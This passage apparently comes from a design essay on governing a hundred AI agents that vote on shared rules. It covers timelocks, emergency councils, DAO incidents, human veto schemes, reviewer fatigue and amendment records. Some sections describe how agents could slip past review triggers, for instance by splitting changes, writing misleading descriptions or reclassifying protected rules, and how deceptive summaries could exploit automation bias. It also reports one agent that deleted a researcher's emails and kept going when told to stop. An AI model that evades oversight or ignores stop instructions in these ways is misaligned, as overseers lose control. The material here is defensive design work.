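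On maths problems, debate reduced variety. Thirty agents that only reviewed their own work kept the equivalent of about six different answers, while those that debated kept 1.8. Accuracy rose from 10% to between 26% and 28% either way, so most of the improvement came from rechecking the work.

The hundred agents should therefore vote by sealed ballot, with no results visible until voting closes. In Polis, agents add their responses to a shared proposal, where later voters can read them. A group that wants to debate could hold one sealed ballot before the debate and another after. If support rose from 45 votes to 80, the firms could check whether the agents had learned something or just followed each other.

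### Whether mixing models helps

Mixing models from different companies makes their answers more independent, but by less than one might expect from the number of companies. When Bertalanič and Fortuna combined Qwen, Llama and Ministral models, the maximum number of independent answers that a debating team of any size could provide rose from about 1.2 to 1.9 on the multiple-choice questions, and from 1.8 to 2.9 in maths. These were small models, and agreement isn't always a fault, since agents also agree when they are all correct.

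Larger models from different companies make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula, three such forecasters count as about 1.2 independent ones. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that more accurate models agree more on their mistakes, so better models may not solve the problem.

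In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select the correct answer. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weak models probably lowered the majority's score too, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

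A population that runs on several models may be better protected against deliberate manipulation. Rehm's fake correction, tailored to one Qwen model, could sway a whole population running on that model. An attacker facing several models would have to find a message that works on most of them.

The operator can estimate the correlation from the trial votes it uses to help choose a threshold, by recording which of the hundred agents err together. If the agents are equivalent to two or three independent voters, 67 votes are weak evidence that a change is safe, and the firms should rely more on the dry run. The vote would still show which firms object, because agents that make the same mistakes can work for owners with different interests.

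## Waiting periods, emergency changes and repair

If 67 votes from similar agents are weak evidence that a change is safe, it helps to leave time after the vote for somebody to find any faults. A timelock, or enforced wait, provides that time. But it also delays urgent repairs, so many groups add an emergency route that bypasses it, and attackers have also used such a route.

### What the wait is for

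Suppose the hundred agents vote on Monday to raise the cap in Rule 12 from 2% to 20%, and the new cap takes effect on Thursday. In those three days, an engineer can read the exact text, a firm can object, and a firm that expects to lose can move its work to another server. But firms can only prepare for the change or leave unless the rulebook gives someone the power to cancel it before it does any harm.

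In 2019 the lending service Compound began requiring administrators to publish changes at least two days before executing them. OpenZeppelin (2019), which audited the code, described this as a move from "instant, forced" changes to "time-delayed, opt-out" ones, since users could now withdraw their money first. Such a delay offers little protection if withdrawing takes longer than the delay. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, therefore includes withdrawal time in its waiting period. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* requires a major change to wait eight days after the vote, then at least as long as a withdrawal takes to clear, then three more days. The whole process, from the first poll to execution, typically takes at least 42 days.

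Waiting periods create their own risks. If an amendment closes a loophole, every agent learns from the announcement that the loophole exists and how long it will stay open. A majority could also cut the wait to zero and then pass whatever it likes, so any reduction should take effect only after the old waiting period has passed. OpenZeppelin noticed the opposite danger, that a faulty instruction could set a delay so long that Compound's timelock became unusable. Compound responded by capping the delay at 30 days.

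### Voting twice, and rules that lapse

Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, in identical wording, with a general election between the two votes. The election gives the public time to object and may change who casts the second vote.

Agents hold no elections between votes, so a second vote is useful only if something else changes. The five independent voters described earlier pass 32% of harmful changes and 68% of useful ones by simple majority. If five new voters of the same kind must also approve, 10% of harmful changes and 47% of useful ones pass. Requiring four votes out of five in a single session lets through about as many harmful changes (9%) but only 34% of useful ones. The second session does better because it adds five new judgements. Five copies of the model that voted the first time would mostly repeat its answer if given the same information.

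Some DAOs use a smaller version of the same idea to guard against last-minute votes. Arbitrum extends voting if a proposal reaches its quorum in the final two days. Lido, a service that invests its users' ether, ends each vote with a phase in which members can object to a late surge of votes. Lido's *Governance Stack* describes this phase as a better kind of timelock.

New information could come from a trial period, in which a change takes effect for a set time and then lapses unless the group adopts it again. Arbitrum DAO's members tried out a code of conduct this way, with a second trial period scheduled to end in January 2026. *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO Procedures to Become Living Documents* then proposed keeping the code outside the constitution, partly because the code might need to change.

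A trial of a 3% cap would show how many jobs each firm finished under it, and the agents could use that record when they voted again. However, agents that approve 98% of proposals, as those in the Claude town did, would probably renew almost anything. A trial also shows only what happens while it lasts, so the fishery laws that would remove an agent once stocks fell could have passed a trial in a month when fish were plentiful.

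### Beanstalk's emergency vote

Beanstalk was a DAO-run project that issued a digital currency designed to stay at one dollar. Under its emergency procedure, a proposal could take effect after 24 hours if it had two-thirds of the votes, according to Halborn, a blockchain security firm. Members gained votes by depositing money in the project.

An attacker submitted two proposals that would empty Beanstalk's funds, then waited out the 24-hour waiting period. The theft took place at about 12:24 UTC on 17 April 2022, according to Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022). The attacker used a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* puts the loan at over a billion dollars. Depositing it gave the attacker 79% of the votes. The proposals passed and took effect, and the attacker repaid the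 loan, all in the same transaction.

Halborn estimates that $181 million left the project and that the attacker kept $76 million. Beanstalk Farms, the development team, valued the stolen user assets at about $77 million. After the attack, the team shut off voting and paused the project.

Beanstalk had a waiting period, but it came before the deciding votes. Members had a day to read the proposals, and apparently nobody understood the danger. They also had no sign that the proposals would pass, because the attacker held a majority only during the transaction that used it. A wait after approval would have let members see that a hostile change had 79% support and given them time to shut off voting before the theft. If the software had also recounted the votes at the end of that wait, a flash loan would have been useless, because the borrower would have had to repay it long before then.

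The two-thirds requirement offered no protection once someone could borrow the votes. The hundred agents would have the same problem if their emergency route required 90 votes but no waiting period, because a firm can start a thousand copies of an agent about as quickly as the attacker could take out a loan.

### Compound's nine-day repair

Seven months before the Beanstalk theft, Compound had the opposite problem. Its Proposal 62, which changed how the service paid rewards in its COMP token, passed by 729,781 votes to none, but the new code contained a mistake that let some users claim far more than they were due.

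The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) quotes Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, as saying that nobody could switch off the payments. Every change had to go through a seven-day process, which BeInCrypto breaks down into two days of review, three of voting and two of timelock. The emergency officer that Compound had created in 2019 could pause borrowing and several other functions, but not these payments.

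| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 September | The faulty change takes effect and exposes up to 280,000 COMP, worth about $80 million. Within hours, a member proposes to suspend rewards |
| 3 October | A user's action exposes another 202,000 COMP, worth about $66 million |
| 6 October | The author of the proposed suspension cancels it |
| 8 October | A repair takes effect |

The figures for 3 October come from Shin (2021), and the later dates from Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). By mid-October, users had returned about 163,000 COMP, but roughly 200,000 were still missing.

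The waiting period gave members a week to inspect Proposal 62, but they missed the mistake, and the wait then kept them from stopping the payments. It did prevent a second mistake. Members approved the suspension by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but its author then cancelled it because it would have broken other companies' services that claimed COMP automatically. A quicker procedure might have put the suspension into effect before it was cancelled. Compound needed a quick way to stop payments more than a quick way to write new code.

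### The DAO and a disputed rescue

The DAO, an investment fund run by code on Ethereum, raised more than $150 million in ether in 2016. On 17 June an attacker began draining it into a separate fund. Bitcoin Magazine reported that, under The DAO's rules, this new fund would not open for 27 days, and the attacker would then need more time to withdraw the money.

The people who ran Ethereum's software used the time to discuss a rescue. They first planned an update that would freeze the stolen ether from 30 June, which Hacking Distributed (2016) expected to allow more time for debate. On 28 June a developer warned that the update had a serious flaw, which an attacker could use to slow the network and crowd out ordinary transactions (Lange, 2016, *Security Alert*). On 20 July the people running the software made a more drastic change, a hard fork, which moved about 12 million ether directly, as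 an exception to Ethereum's normal rules (Buterin, 2016, *The DAO Hard Fork Completed*).

Many users thought the fork broke Ethereum's promise to run every program as written. Critics also objected, according to Fortune (2016), that some influential supporters of the fork had put money into The DAO and stood to get it back. Some users kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the thief still held the stolen coins. By September, all Ethereum Classic coins together were worth $119 million.

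The 27 days made a rescue possible, but no rule specified who could order one or on what grounds. The ten firms could easily end up in the same dispute if a harmful amendment were about to take effect. The company that runs the server could cancel the amendment, but if that company also had jobs at stake, the firms that lost would have reason to doubt its motives. Before their agents start work, the firms should therefore agree on who may cancel an amendment and on what grounds.

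### Councils that can act at once

Arbitrum decides in advance who can make emergency changes. Its Security Council has twelve members, and any nine can install a software change with no delay, but only in a true security emergency. They must publish a full report afterwards. Token holders elect half the council each year, and can reduce or abolish its powers through the slow procedure for major changes. The constitution recommends that no organisation hold more than three seats, because four members can block a decision.

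The council used this power twice in the spring of 2026. In April, thieves took $292 million from the Kelp DAO project and held some of it on Arbitrum. Arbitrum DAO's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council briefly changed a core program so that the council could send a transaction in the thieves' name. The council moved 30,766 ether to a frozen address and then restored the original program. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) puts the value of that ether at about $71 million.

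Only a vote of the members can release the ether. They had approved a release in a preliminary poll by May, but the remaining steps included a three-day delay and a vote lasting 14 to 16 days, according to Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order*. Lawyers for people with court judgments against North Korea and Iran had also claimed the ether, The Defiant reports, but a court let the vote go ahead.

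The second emergency concerned the timelock itself. A flaw would have let anyone stop the DAO from carrying out major changes. According to the council's notice of 24 May, Arbitrum DAO's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), members learned of the flaw early on 22 May and, about 66 hours later, blocked the one message that could trigger it. Any such message would first have waited seven days in a queue, so the council did not have to act immediately.

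Arbitrum's council is restricted only in when it may act. Once nine members decide that an emergency exists, they can change almost anything, though people often describe such councils as having narrow powers. Several members who praised the April freeze asked for published criteria, and one pointed out that the council had shown it could act in the name of any address.

The council at ENS, a DAO that manages names for blockchain addresses, has much less power. It can cancel a proposal that members have approved, but ENS DAO gives it no power to propose or amend anything. If attackers took over the council, they could cancel every proposal, including one to abolish it. The designers therefore added an expiry date, and ENS DAO notes that anyone can remove the council's power after two years. As that date approached, katherine.eth proposed a successor with a tighter mandate in *Election of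 the New ENS DAO Security Council*. Five of the new council's eight members must agree before it can act.

### Lido lets objectors lengthen the wait

Lido's users deposit ether and receive a token called stETH, which they can later exchange back for ether. Holders of another token, LDO, vote on the rules, so they could pass a change that harms the users, who have no vote. In 2025 LDO holders adopted a system called dual governance to guard against this, as The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* reports.

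An approved change normally waits three days. Users who object can deposit stETH in a special account, and Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance* sets out what follows in 2026:

| Share of all stETH deposited | Wait before changes can take effect |
|---|---|
| Less than 1% | 3 days |
| 1% | 5 days |
| Between 1% and 10% | Rises to 45 days |
| 10% or more | Until the objectors have withdrawn their money |

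Lido DAO's *LIP-28*, the proposal that set the thresholds, makes the wait grow in proportion to deposits. If R is the percentage deposited, a straight line between the two thresholds gives:

wait in days = 5 + 40 × (R − 1) / 9

Deposits of 5.5% would thus produce a wait of 25 days. During that time, the DAO can cancel the change, and objectors can take back their deposits after five hours. Past 10%, everyone who has deposited must leave, and their ether stays locked for a further 60 to 180 days. Objectors therefore give up much more to force a full stop than to get a short delay. A wealthy user could still hold up a good repair for five days, though a cooling-off period afterwards lets pending changes through.

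Objectors do not appear to have reached even the 1% threshold so far, so the system has yet to face a real dispute. This may be because the threat of delay discourages bad proposals, or because nobody would have made any anyway.

The ten firms could apply the same principle by having each objecting firm give up part of its reserved computing until it withdrew its objection. Each objecting firm would add a day to the wait. A firm could then delay a change that threatened it, but would keep losing computing if it objected to every change. This would not deter a firm with idle capacity, which could obstruct the others by giving up computing it wasn't using.

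### Agents in seconds, people in days

The hundred agents could propose, test and approve a change in a few minutes, but the length of the wait should depend on the people and checks it is there for. A change approved at 5 pm on a Friday might not reach a reviewer until 9 am on Monday, 64 hours later. If the review takes four hours and a firm needs another day to move its jobs, the wait should be at least 92 hours. Counting only working hours would stop agents from timing a change for the weekend.

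Response times for agents seem not to have been measured, but Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, studied how quickly people stop attacks on blockchain projects. In 52 well-documented cases, individuals or small groups with their own keys typically contained the damage in about 30 minutes, while councils took 60 to 90 minutes and votes took days or weeks. These people were responding to an alarm, so finding a hidden fault in a new rule without one will probably take longer.

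When agents change rules quickly, a long wait can make dry-run results out of date. If they approve ten changes a day and each waits four days, about forty are pending at any time. A new cap that worked well in Monday's dry run may take effect on Friday under rules that dozens of other changes have altered. The software should repeat the dry run just before a change takes effect. Adopting changes in weekly batches would also let the software test them together.

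Repairs need separate consideration because a faulty rule can do harm during the wait. Suppose such a rule lets one firm use another's guaranteed computing. If the repair had to wait four days, the second firm would lose four days of work, but a person who suspended the rule within 30 minutes would limit the loss to about 2% of one day's computing.

Some harm happens too fast even for that, as the Beanstalk theft did. Elem and Talmon describe the Credible Layer, which tests each transaction against conditions that must always hold and drops any transaction that would break them. Such a test, like the server's check on each firm's guaranteed share, covers only the harms that someone thought to list, so people still need a way to suspend a rule.

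### Who ends an emergency

A power to pause is safer than a power to rewrite because it leaves fewer ways to do harm. A bad pause wastes time, although that can be expensive if it stops all ten firms from working. A power to rewrite also lets whoever declares the emergency decide who gains from it.

Holding a vote doesn't remove this danger. In June 2022, members of the lending service Solend voted to give its team emergency powers to take over one large account whose forced sale threatened the service. The next day they cancelled those powers by 1,480,264 votes to 3,535, according to Fortune (2022), and lengthened future votes to one day. Under Arbitrum DAO's voting procedures, the proposer decides whether a proposal counts as an emergency vote.

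Compound's emergency officer can act alone to pause a function, but only the administrator can restart it, after the usual two-day wait. An officer therefore can't quietly reverse a pause made in panic, or impose one in bad faith and bargain over when it ends. But because the pause lasts until the administrator acts, the members must be able to replace the officer. OpenZeppelin found that a hostile officer could block its own replacement in the first version, and Compound corrected this.

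Lido also has a committee that can pause withdrawals, but the pause expires after a fixed time, long enough for the DAO to vote on a remedy. The committee then loses its power until the DAO elects it again. Having emergency powers expire works better than asking the people who hold them whether they still need them. Elem and Talmon point to Israel, which has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948, partly because other laws came to depend on it.

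Besides limiting how long each pause lasts, rules can set an expiry date for the power to pause. Balancer, a trading service, did this for each pool of funds so that users could eventually be sure nobody would interfere. When an attacker exploited a flaw in November 2025, the team could pause newer pools but not older ones, where the power had expired. Elem and Talmon therefore recommend ending the power only after security milestones, such as a long period in which paid testers find no serious flaw. StakeWise, another service caught up in the attack, used its emergency powers to recover $20.7 million, and its team then called a vote on giving up those powers.

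For the hundred agents, any one of the ten firms could be allowed to suspend a newly adopted rule for three days, during which the old version would apply. The firm could not write a replacement or suspend anything else until the other firms renewed its power. Extending the suspension would require the agreement of six of the other nine firms. Without their agreement, the new rule would come back into force, even if it was faulty. If the old rule instead stayed in force until the firms agreed, any one firm could defeat an amendment that all hundred agents had approved.

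## The human veto

One firm's power to suspend a new rule for three days is a weak, temporary kind of human veto. A full veto can stop a change permanently. It can take the form of prior approval, where a change takes effect only after a person approves it, or override, where a change the agents have passed stands unless a person stops it.

### When nobody answers

| The reviewer is | Prior approval | Override |
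|---|---|---|
| Silent | The change waits | The change takes effect |
| Away for a week | Every change waits, including urgent repairs | Every change takes effect, including harmful ones |
| Misled | The reviewer approves a harmful change | The reviewer lets a harmful change through, but can reverse it once the harm shows |

Anthropic says that when an unattended run of its coding agent, Claude Code, starts in manual mode, the software denies any action that needs approval unless the user has allowed it beforehand, for example with a rule.

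The European Union uses override for some changes to the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission can change certain details of the Act, but under a 2026 amendment published on EUR-Lex, such a change takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months, so it can get more time to review a change without having to object.

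Deception defeats both forms of veto. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and counted user review as part of the problem in 105 of them. Most of those users had set the software to approve everything, but 31 reports involved prompts that showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

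The hundred agents could use both forms. Their protected rules already need a panel's approval, which suits changes that are rare and risky. For ordinary rules, a human override during the waiting period would usually be enough, because the agents can correct a bad cap at the next vote. The panel should also be able to reverse a change it has approved, in case the proposal was misleading.

### Approve, reject or escalate

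A veto can be one part of a larger decision rule. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes such a rule for agents that operate cloud servers. Before an agent can shut down a server, for example, software records the proposed action, the state of the system, the relevant policies, the risk and the exact limits of the permission. Several evaluators, which may be programs or people, examine this record. Each approves, rejects or abstains, and some may hold a veto.

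If k is the number of approvals needed and r is the number of rejections that blocks an action, the rule is:

- **Reject** if any veto holder rejects, or if at least r evaluators reject.
- **Approve** if no veto holder rejects, fewer than r evaluators reject, and at least k approve.
- **Escalate** in every other case. The action does not go ahead in the meantime.

The prototype by He and Yu has seven evaluators in five classes. Two check written policy, two check connected systems, one assesses risk, one simulates the effects and one refers the case to a person. High-risk actions need four approvals from at least three classes. For protected resources, the person and the two evaluators that check connected systems also have vetoes.

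The ten firms could apply the same rule to a proposal to abolish the cap in Rule 12. In this example, they use seven such evaluators and require four approvals. Three rejections block the change, and only the person has a veto.

| Approvals | Rejections | Abstentions | The person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | Approves | Approve |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | Rejects | Reject |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | Approves | Reject |
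| 3 | 2 | 2 | Approves | Escalate |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | Abstains | Approve |

In the last row, the change passes because the person did not respond, so the basic rule creates an override. He and Yu also let an operator require a response from a particular class of evaluator, and cases without that response escalate. If the firms use this setting to require the person's approval, the veto changes from an override to prior approval.

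The firms also need to decide who reviews an escalated proposal. Returning it to the person who has just approved it would add nothing, so the firms could send it to a panel instead, and the proposal would fail if the panel did not approve it by a set deadline.

In a simulation with 10,000 requests, the prototype blocked or escalated all 2,400 unsafe ones, while a policy check alone let 336 through. But the researchers had inserted the faults themselves, so the test mostly shows that the software applied its rules correctly. Recognising a bad amendment is harder than recognising an out-of-date record. He and Yu also warn that evaluators with the same data source or blind spot provide less protection than the same number of independent evaluators.

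### Seven hours a day

The automated part of the prototype took 58 milliseconds on average, but people take much longer. If each of the hundred agents makes one proposal a week and each review takes 30 minutes, the reviews take 50 hours a week, or 10 hours a day for one person working five days. A thousand agents would need 500 hours of review a week, enough to occupy about nine people for eight hours every day, including weekends.

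Holding the agents' vote first would reduce the reviewer's work if the agents were selective. In Rehm's fishery, the agents enacted about a quarter of valid proposals. At that rate, a reviewer for the hundred agents would see three or four changes a day and need less than two hours. But agents that approve 98% of proposals, like those in the Claude town, would leave almost all the work to the reviewer.

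### How much reviewers catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But in a test with 1,053 paid testers, only 143 (13.6%) refused a request whose text had been changed to a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

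Anthropic had a commercial interest in these results and used them to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake. Even so, the difference is very large.

People may review amendments more carefully than commands. An amendment is more like a plan than a command, and Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents. But users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, so this figure doesn't measure how often they notice danger.

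Reviewers did better in an experiment with short sessions and plain descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task.

People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven bad ones. Another group decided only on ten actions that a model had flagged, including all seven bad ones, and blocked 53.9% of the seven. Flagging nearly halved the number of decisions people had to make, but it did not make them more likely to block the bad actions.

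A third group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw, and overall the group blocked only about 40% of such actions. Firms that write rules in advance to save a panel's time may find that most of those rules still require the panel to decide.

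Part of the difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Reviewers also have too many jobs at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who pursue their own goals while checking an agent's accuracy, judging its safety and trying to foresee the consequences. It argues that human oversight works only if people can independently see what the agent is doing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Software should therefore not treat a long run of approvals as permission to stop asking.

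### Reducing the reviewer's workload

A hundred proposals a week take 50 hours to review at 30 minutes each. The estimates below illustrate how different remedies could reduce that.

| Remedy | Example | Hours a week | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by risk | Review the 30 riskiest proposals | 15 | The sorter may miss a dangerous change |
| Batching | Review 20 groups of five related proposals | 37 | A bad change can hide among good ones |
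| Sampling | Review 20 proposals at random | 10 | Four in five harmful changes go unread |
| Limiting proposals | Let each firm make three a week | 15 | Firms may pack several changes into one proposal |
| AI summaries | Spend ten minutes on each summary | 17 | The summary may omit the harm |

The batching estimate assumes that a reviewer spends ten of the 30 minutes understanding the existing rule and needs to do this only once per group. The reviewer should still decide on each proposal separately, to avoid approving a bad change along with the rest of the batch.

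Sorting can improve safety as well as save time, if reviewer fatigue is severe enough. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending the reviewer all 125 test actions let 57% of the dangerous actions through. The best setting sent 64% of all actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. The simulation involved no people, so this result follows largely from the assumed fatigue, though Anthropic's testers also did worse as requests accumulated.

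How well work is sorted for human review also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems with almost the same accuracy when working alone. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, presumably because the second was better at identifying its own likely mistakes.

Random sampling works better as an audit than as a veto, because a harmful rule that nobody reads still binds every agent. If five harmful changes pass in a month, a random sample of one in five changes has about a 67% chance of including at least one of them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) also recommends reserving some decisions for people to make themselves, which helps them stay engaged and keep their skills.

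Limits on proposals prevent a firm from deliberately tiring the reviewer. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action behind routine ones. When the software sent most routine actions to the reviewer, 50 of them gave the malicious action a 40% chance of approval. When it sent about a quarter, the attack began to work only at about 100 routine actions. The limits must apply to each firm, not to each agent.

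AI summaries should come from a model that the proposer doesn't control. Even then, Reid and colleagues point out that an AI judge can make the same errors as the agents it assesses, or agree with them too readily. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit automation bias.

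Adding a person to an automatic check may achieve little. In Anthropic's test, the check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Together they would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. A reviewer is more likely to help by looking at different evidence from the check, such as the original text and the dry run's list of affected firms.

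For the hundred agents, I would combine a limit of three proposals per firm per week with a vote before human review. If a quarter passed, seven or eight changes a week would reach a person, who could review them in about 15 hours at two hours each.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias.

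As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. Under the amending law on EUR-Lex, they start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I.

Article 14 mainly requires that people be able to override the system. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where it requires prior approval by a very small panel. At least two qualified people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

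The article sets no minimum number of harmful outputs that a person must catch. Sharing a computing budget would probably not make the hundred agents high-risk, but their tasks could. If they screened job applicants, for example, their operators would need to know whether an amendment had changed how the screening worked.

### A veto shared by ten owners

A company that owns all the agents can decide who holds the veto, but that choice is a source of conflict when the agents have ten owners. Reid and colleagues distinguish shared systems whose members set the rules together from those where one mediating party sets them. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) similarly contrasts a main enterprise that dictates rules and oversight with organisations that decide both together as equals.

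The company that runs the ten firms' server might not be a neutral veto holder, even if it had no jobs of its own at stake. For instance, if it sells extra computing, a tight cap in Rule 12 could bring it more business.

Giving the veto to a panel reduces the power of any one person, but the result depends on how many members must object. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones and 6% of those the task required. If five reviewers were equally good at judging amendments and decided independently, they would stop these shares of changes:

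| Who must object | Harmful changes stopped | Useful changes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 60% | 6% |
| Any one of five | 99% | 27% |
| Any two of five | 91% | 3% |
| Any three of five | 68% | 0.2% |

A veto that requires objections from two of five people is better on both counts than a veto with a single holder. If each of the ten firms had its own veto, honest mistakes alone would stop 46% of useful changes.

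But a panel can't make up for very poor reviewing. If each member caught only 13.6% of harmful changes, as Anthropic's testers did, a panel of five that needed two objections to block a change would stop 14%, barely more than one reviewer, and take five times as many hours. The calculation also assumes that members judge independently, but five people who read the same misleading summary may all miss the same fault.

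Conflicts of interest are harder to remove. Ruan and Zhang require members of AgentCity's override panel to step aside from cases involving their own agents. If the ten firms supplied the members, that requirement would leave nobody to judge a change to Rule 12, which affects all ten. The firms could instead jointly appoint five outsiders for fixed terms and pay them from a common fund. A firm that expected to lose from a change could present its case to the panel but not vote.

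### The case against broad vetoes

The most practical objection is that people become a bottleneck. If every change needs human approval, one person's illness can stop a thousand agents from fixing their rules. Schneider raises a related problem in *Constitutional agents for online governance*: using AI in governance probably just shifts people's effort to managing the bots. Requiring prior approval only for protected rules largely solves the bottleneck, though agents may then keep changes out of the protected tier to avoid the delay.

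A veto can also make the group less safe if it becomes a rubber stamp, because firms that believe a panel reads every change may stop checking changes themselves. Regular tests can show whether the panel is scrutinizing what it approves. The firms could occasionally slip a harmful proposal into the panel's work, with software that prevents it from taking effect, and record whether anyone objects. If the panel caught only one planted proposal in seven, the firms would know not to rely on it. Reid and colleagues suggest another test, in which reviewers reconstruct how a completed decision came about and where someone could have intervened.

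The objection about capture is harder to answer. A veto holder can't write rules, but it can demand something in exchange for its consent. If one firm controlled the veto, it could block the repeal of a rule that favoured it, or refuse every change until the others gave it more computing power.

The firms could limit obstruction by requiring every veto to cite a ground agreed in advance, such as a threat to a guaranteed share or a false description. For ordinary rules, they could also let eight of the ten firms overrule a veto, but this would weaken the veto's protection for a firm that the other nine wanted to exploit.

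### Keeping the trigger out of the agents' reach

The veto is in the locked tier because it would protect little if the agents it restrains could repeal it. Allowing them to repeal it with the panel's consent would be less safe than locking it, since a tired reviewer might approve the repeal among dozens of routine changes.

Writing that protection as advice is not enough. *Governance Constitution* (Schneider, 2026) provides an example rulebook for a bot that helps run an online community. Two-thirds of the members can halt or reverse the bot's actions. However, amendments need only three times as many votes for as against, and the text states only that amendments "should maintain" the oversight mechanisms, so a large enough majority could apparently remove them. Schneider suggests elsewhere that a platform hosting many communities could place its own constitution above theirs, which is roughly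 what the firms' locked tier does.

The test that decides which changes need a person's review must also be in the locked tier. In He and Yu's prototype, a change classed as low-risk needs only three approvals, and no evaluator can veto it. Agents that could edit the classification could therefore avoid the veto without changing the clause that creates it. They could do the same in the hundred-agent rulebook by moving penalties from the protected tier to the ordinary one.

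Agents can also get around a trigger without amending it. If a person must review any change that raises the cap in Rule 12 by more than two percentage points, five separate increases of two points would take the cap from 2% to 12% without review. The software should therefore add up all the changes made to a rule over a set period, such as the past month.

A language model's judgement alone is a weak trigger for human review. Yan tested a classifier that assigned software tools to categories such as spending money or deleting files, using only the tools' names, descriptions and input formats. It failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced this only to 11%, because the classifier was confident in many of its errors. The test did not include deliberately misleading descriptions, which agents trying to avoid a review would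 have reason to write.

The trigger should therefore rely first on facts that software can check, such as which rule a proposal alters, which powers it uses and how much computing it moves between firms. Some effects appear only later, so the panel also needs the power to review changes that did not set off the trigger.

Software outside the agents' control must enforce the veto. Yan reports that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to. For the ten firms, the program that loads the rulebook should refuse any reviewable change that lacks the panel's signature, and the agents should have no access to the signing key.

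## Records, rollback and rule change outside the procedure

A loader that checks for the panel's signature keeps out changes the panel never approved. But if the cap in Rule 12 starts causing problems six months later, the signature won't help the ten firms find out who proposed the cap, what the test results were or what the voters read. For that, they need a record of each amendment and a reason to trust it. They also need a way to notice when rules change without an amendment.

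### What to write down

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, list what software should store about each action an agent takes. Their list includes the policy version in force, the person who approved the action, the prompt that person saw, the effects, and hashes that identify the agent's code. An amendment record can follow the same pattern. For a change to the cap, it might contain:

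| Field | Example | Why the firms need it |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new text | "2% of the daily budget" becomes "3%" | To restore the old rule |
| Proposer and owner | Agent 47, owned by Firm C | To see who stood to gain |
| Model versions | The proposer's and every voter's | To find other votes by a model that turns out to be faulty |
| Test results | Dry run on last month's jobs, firm by firm | To compare the forecast with what happened |
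| What voters saw | The exact ballot, summary and preview | To detect a misleading description |
| Votes and reasons | 58 for, 42 against | To see who objected, and on what grounds |
| Veto decision | No objection from the panel | To know whether anyone reviewed the change |
| Time of effect | 14 May, 09:00 UTC | To know which version covered a given job |

Storing the ballot matters as much as storing the rule, because voters in Rehm's fishery usually saw a one-sentence summary of a proposed law, and the law's code would not explain why it passed.

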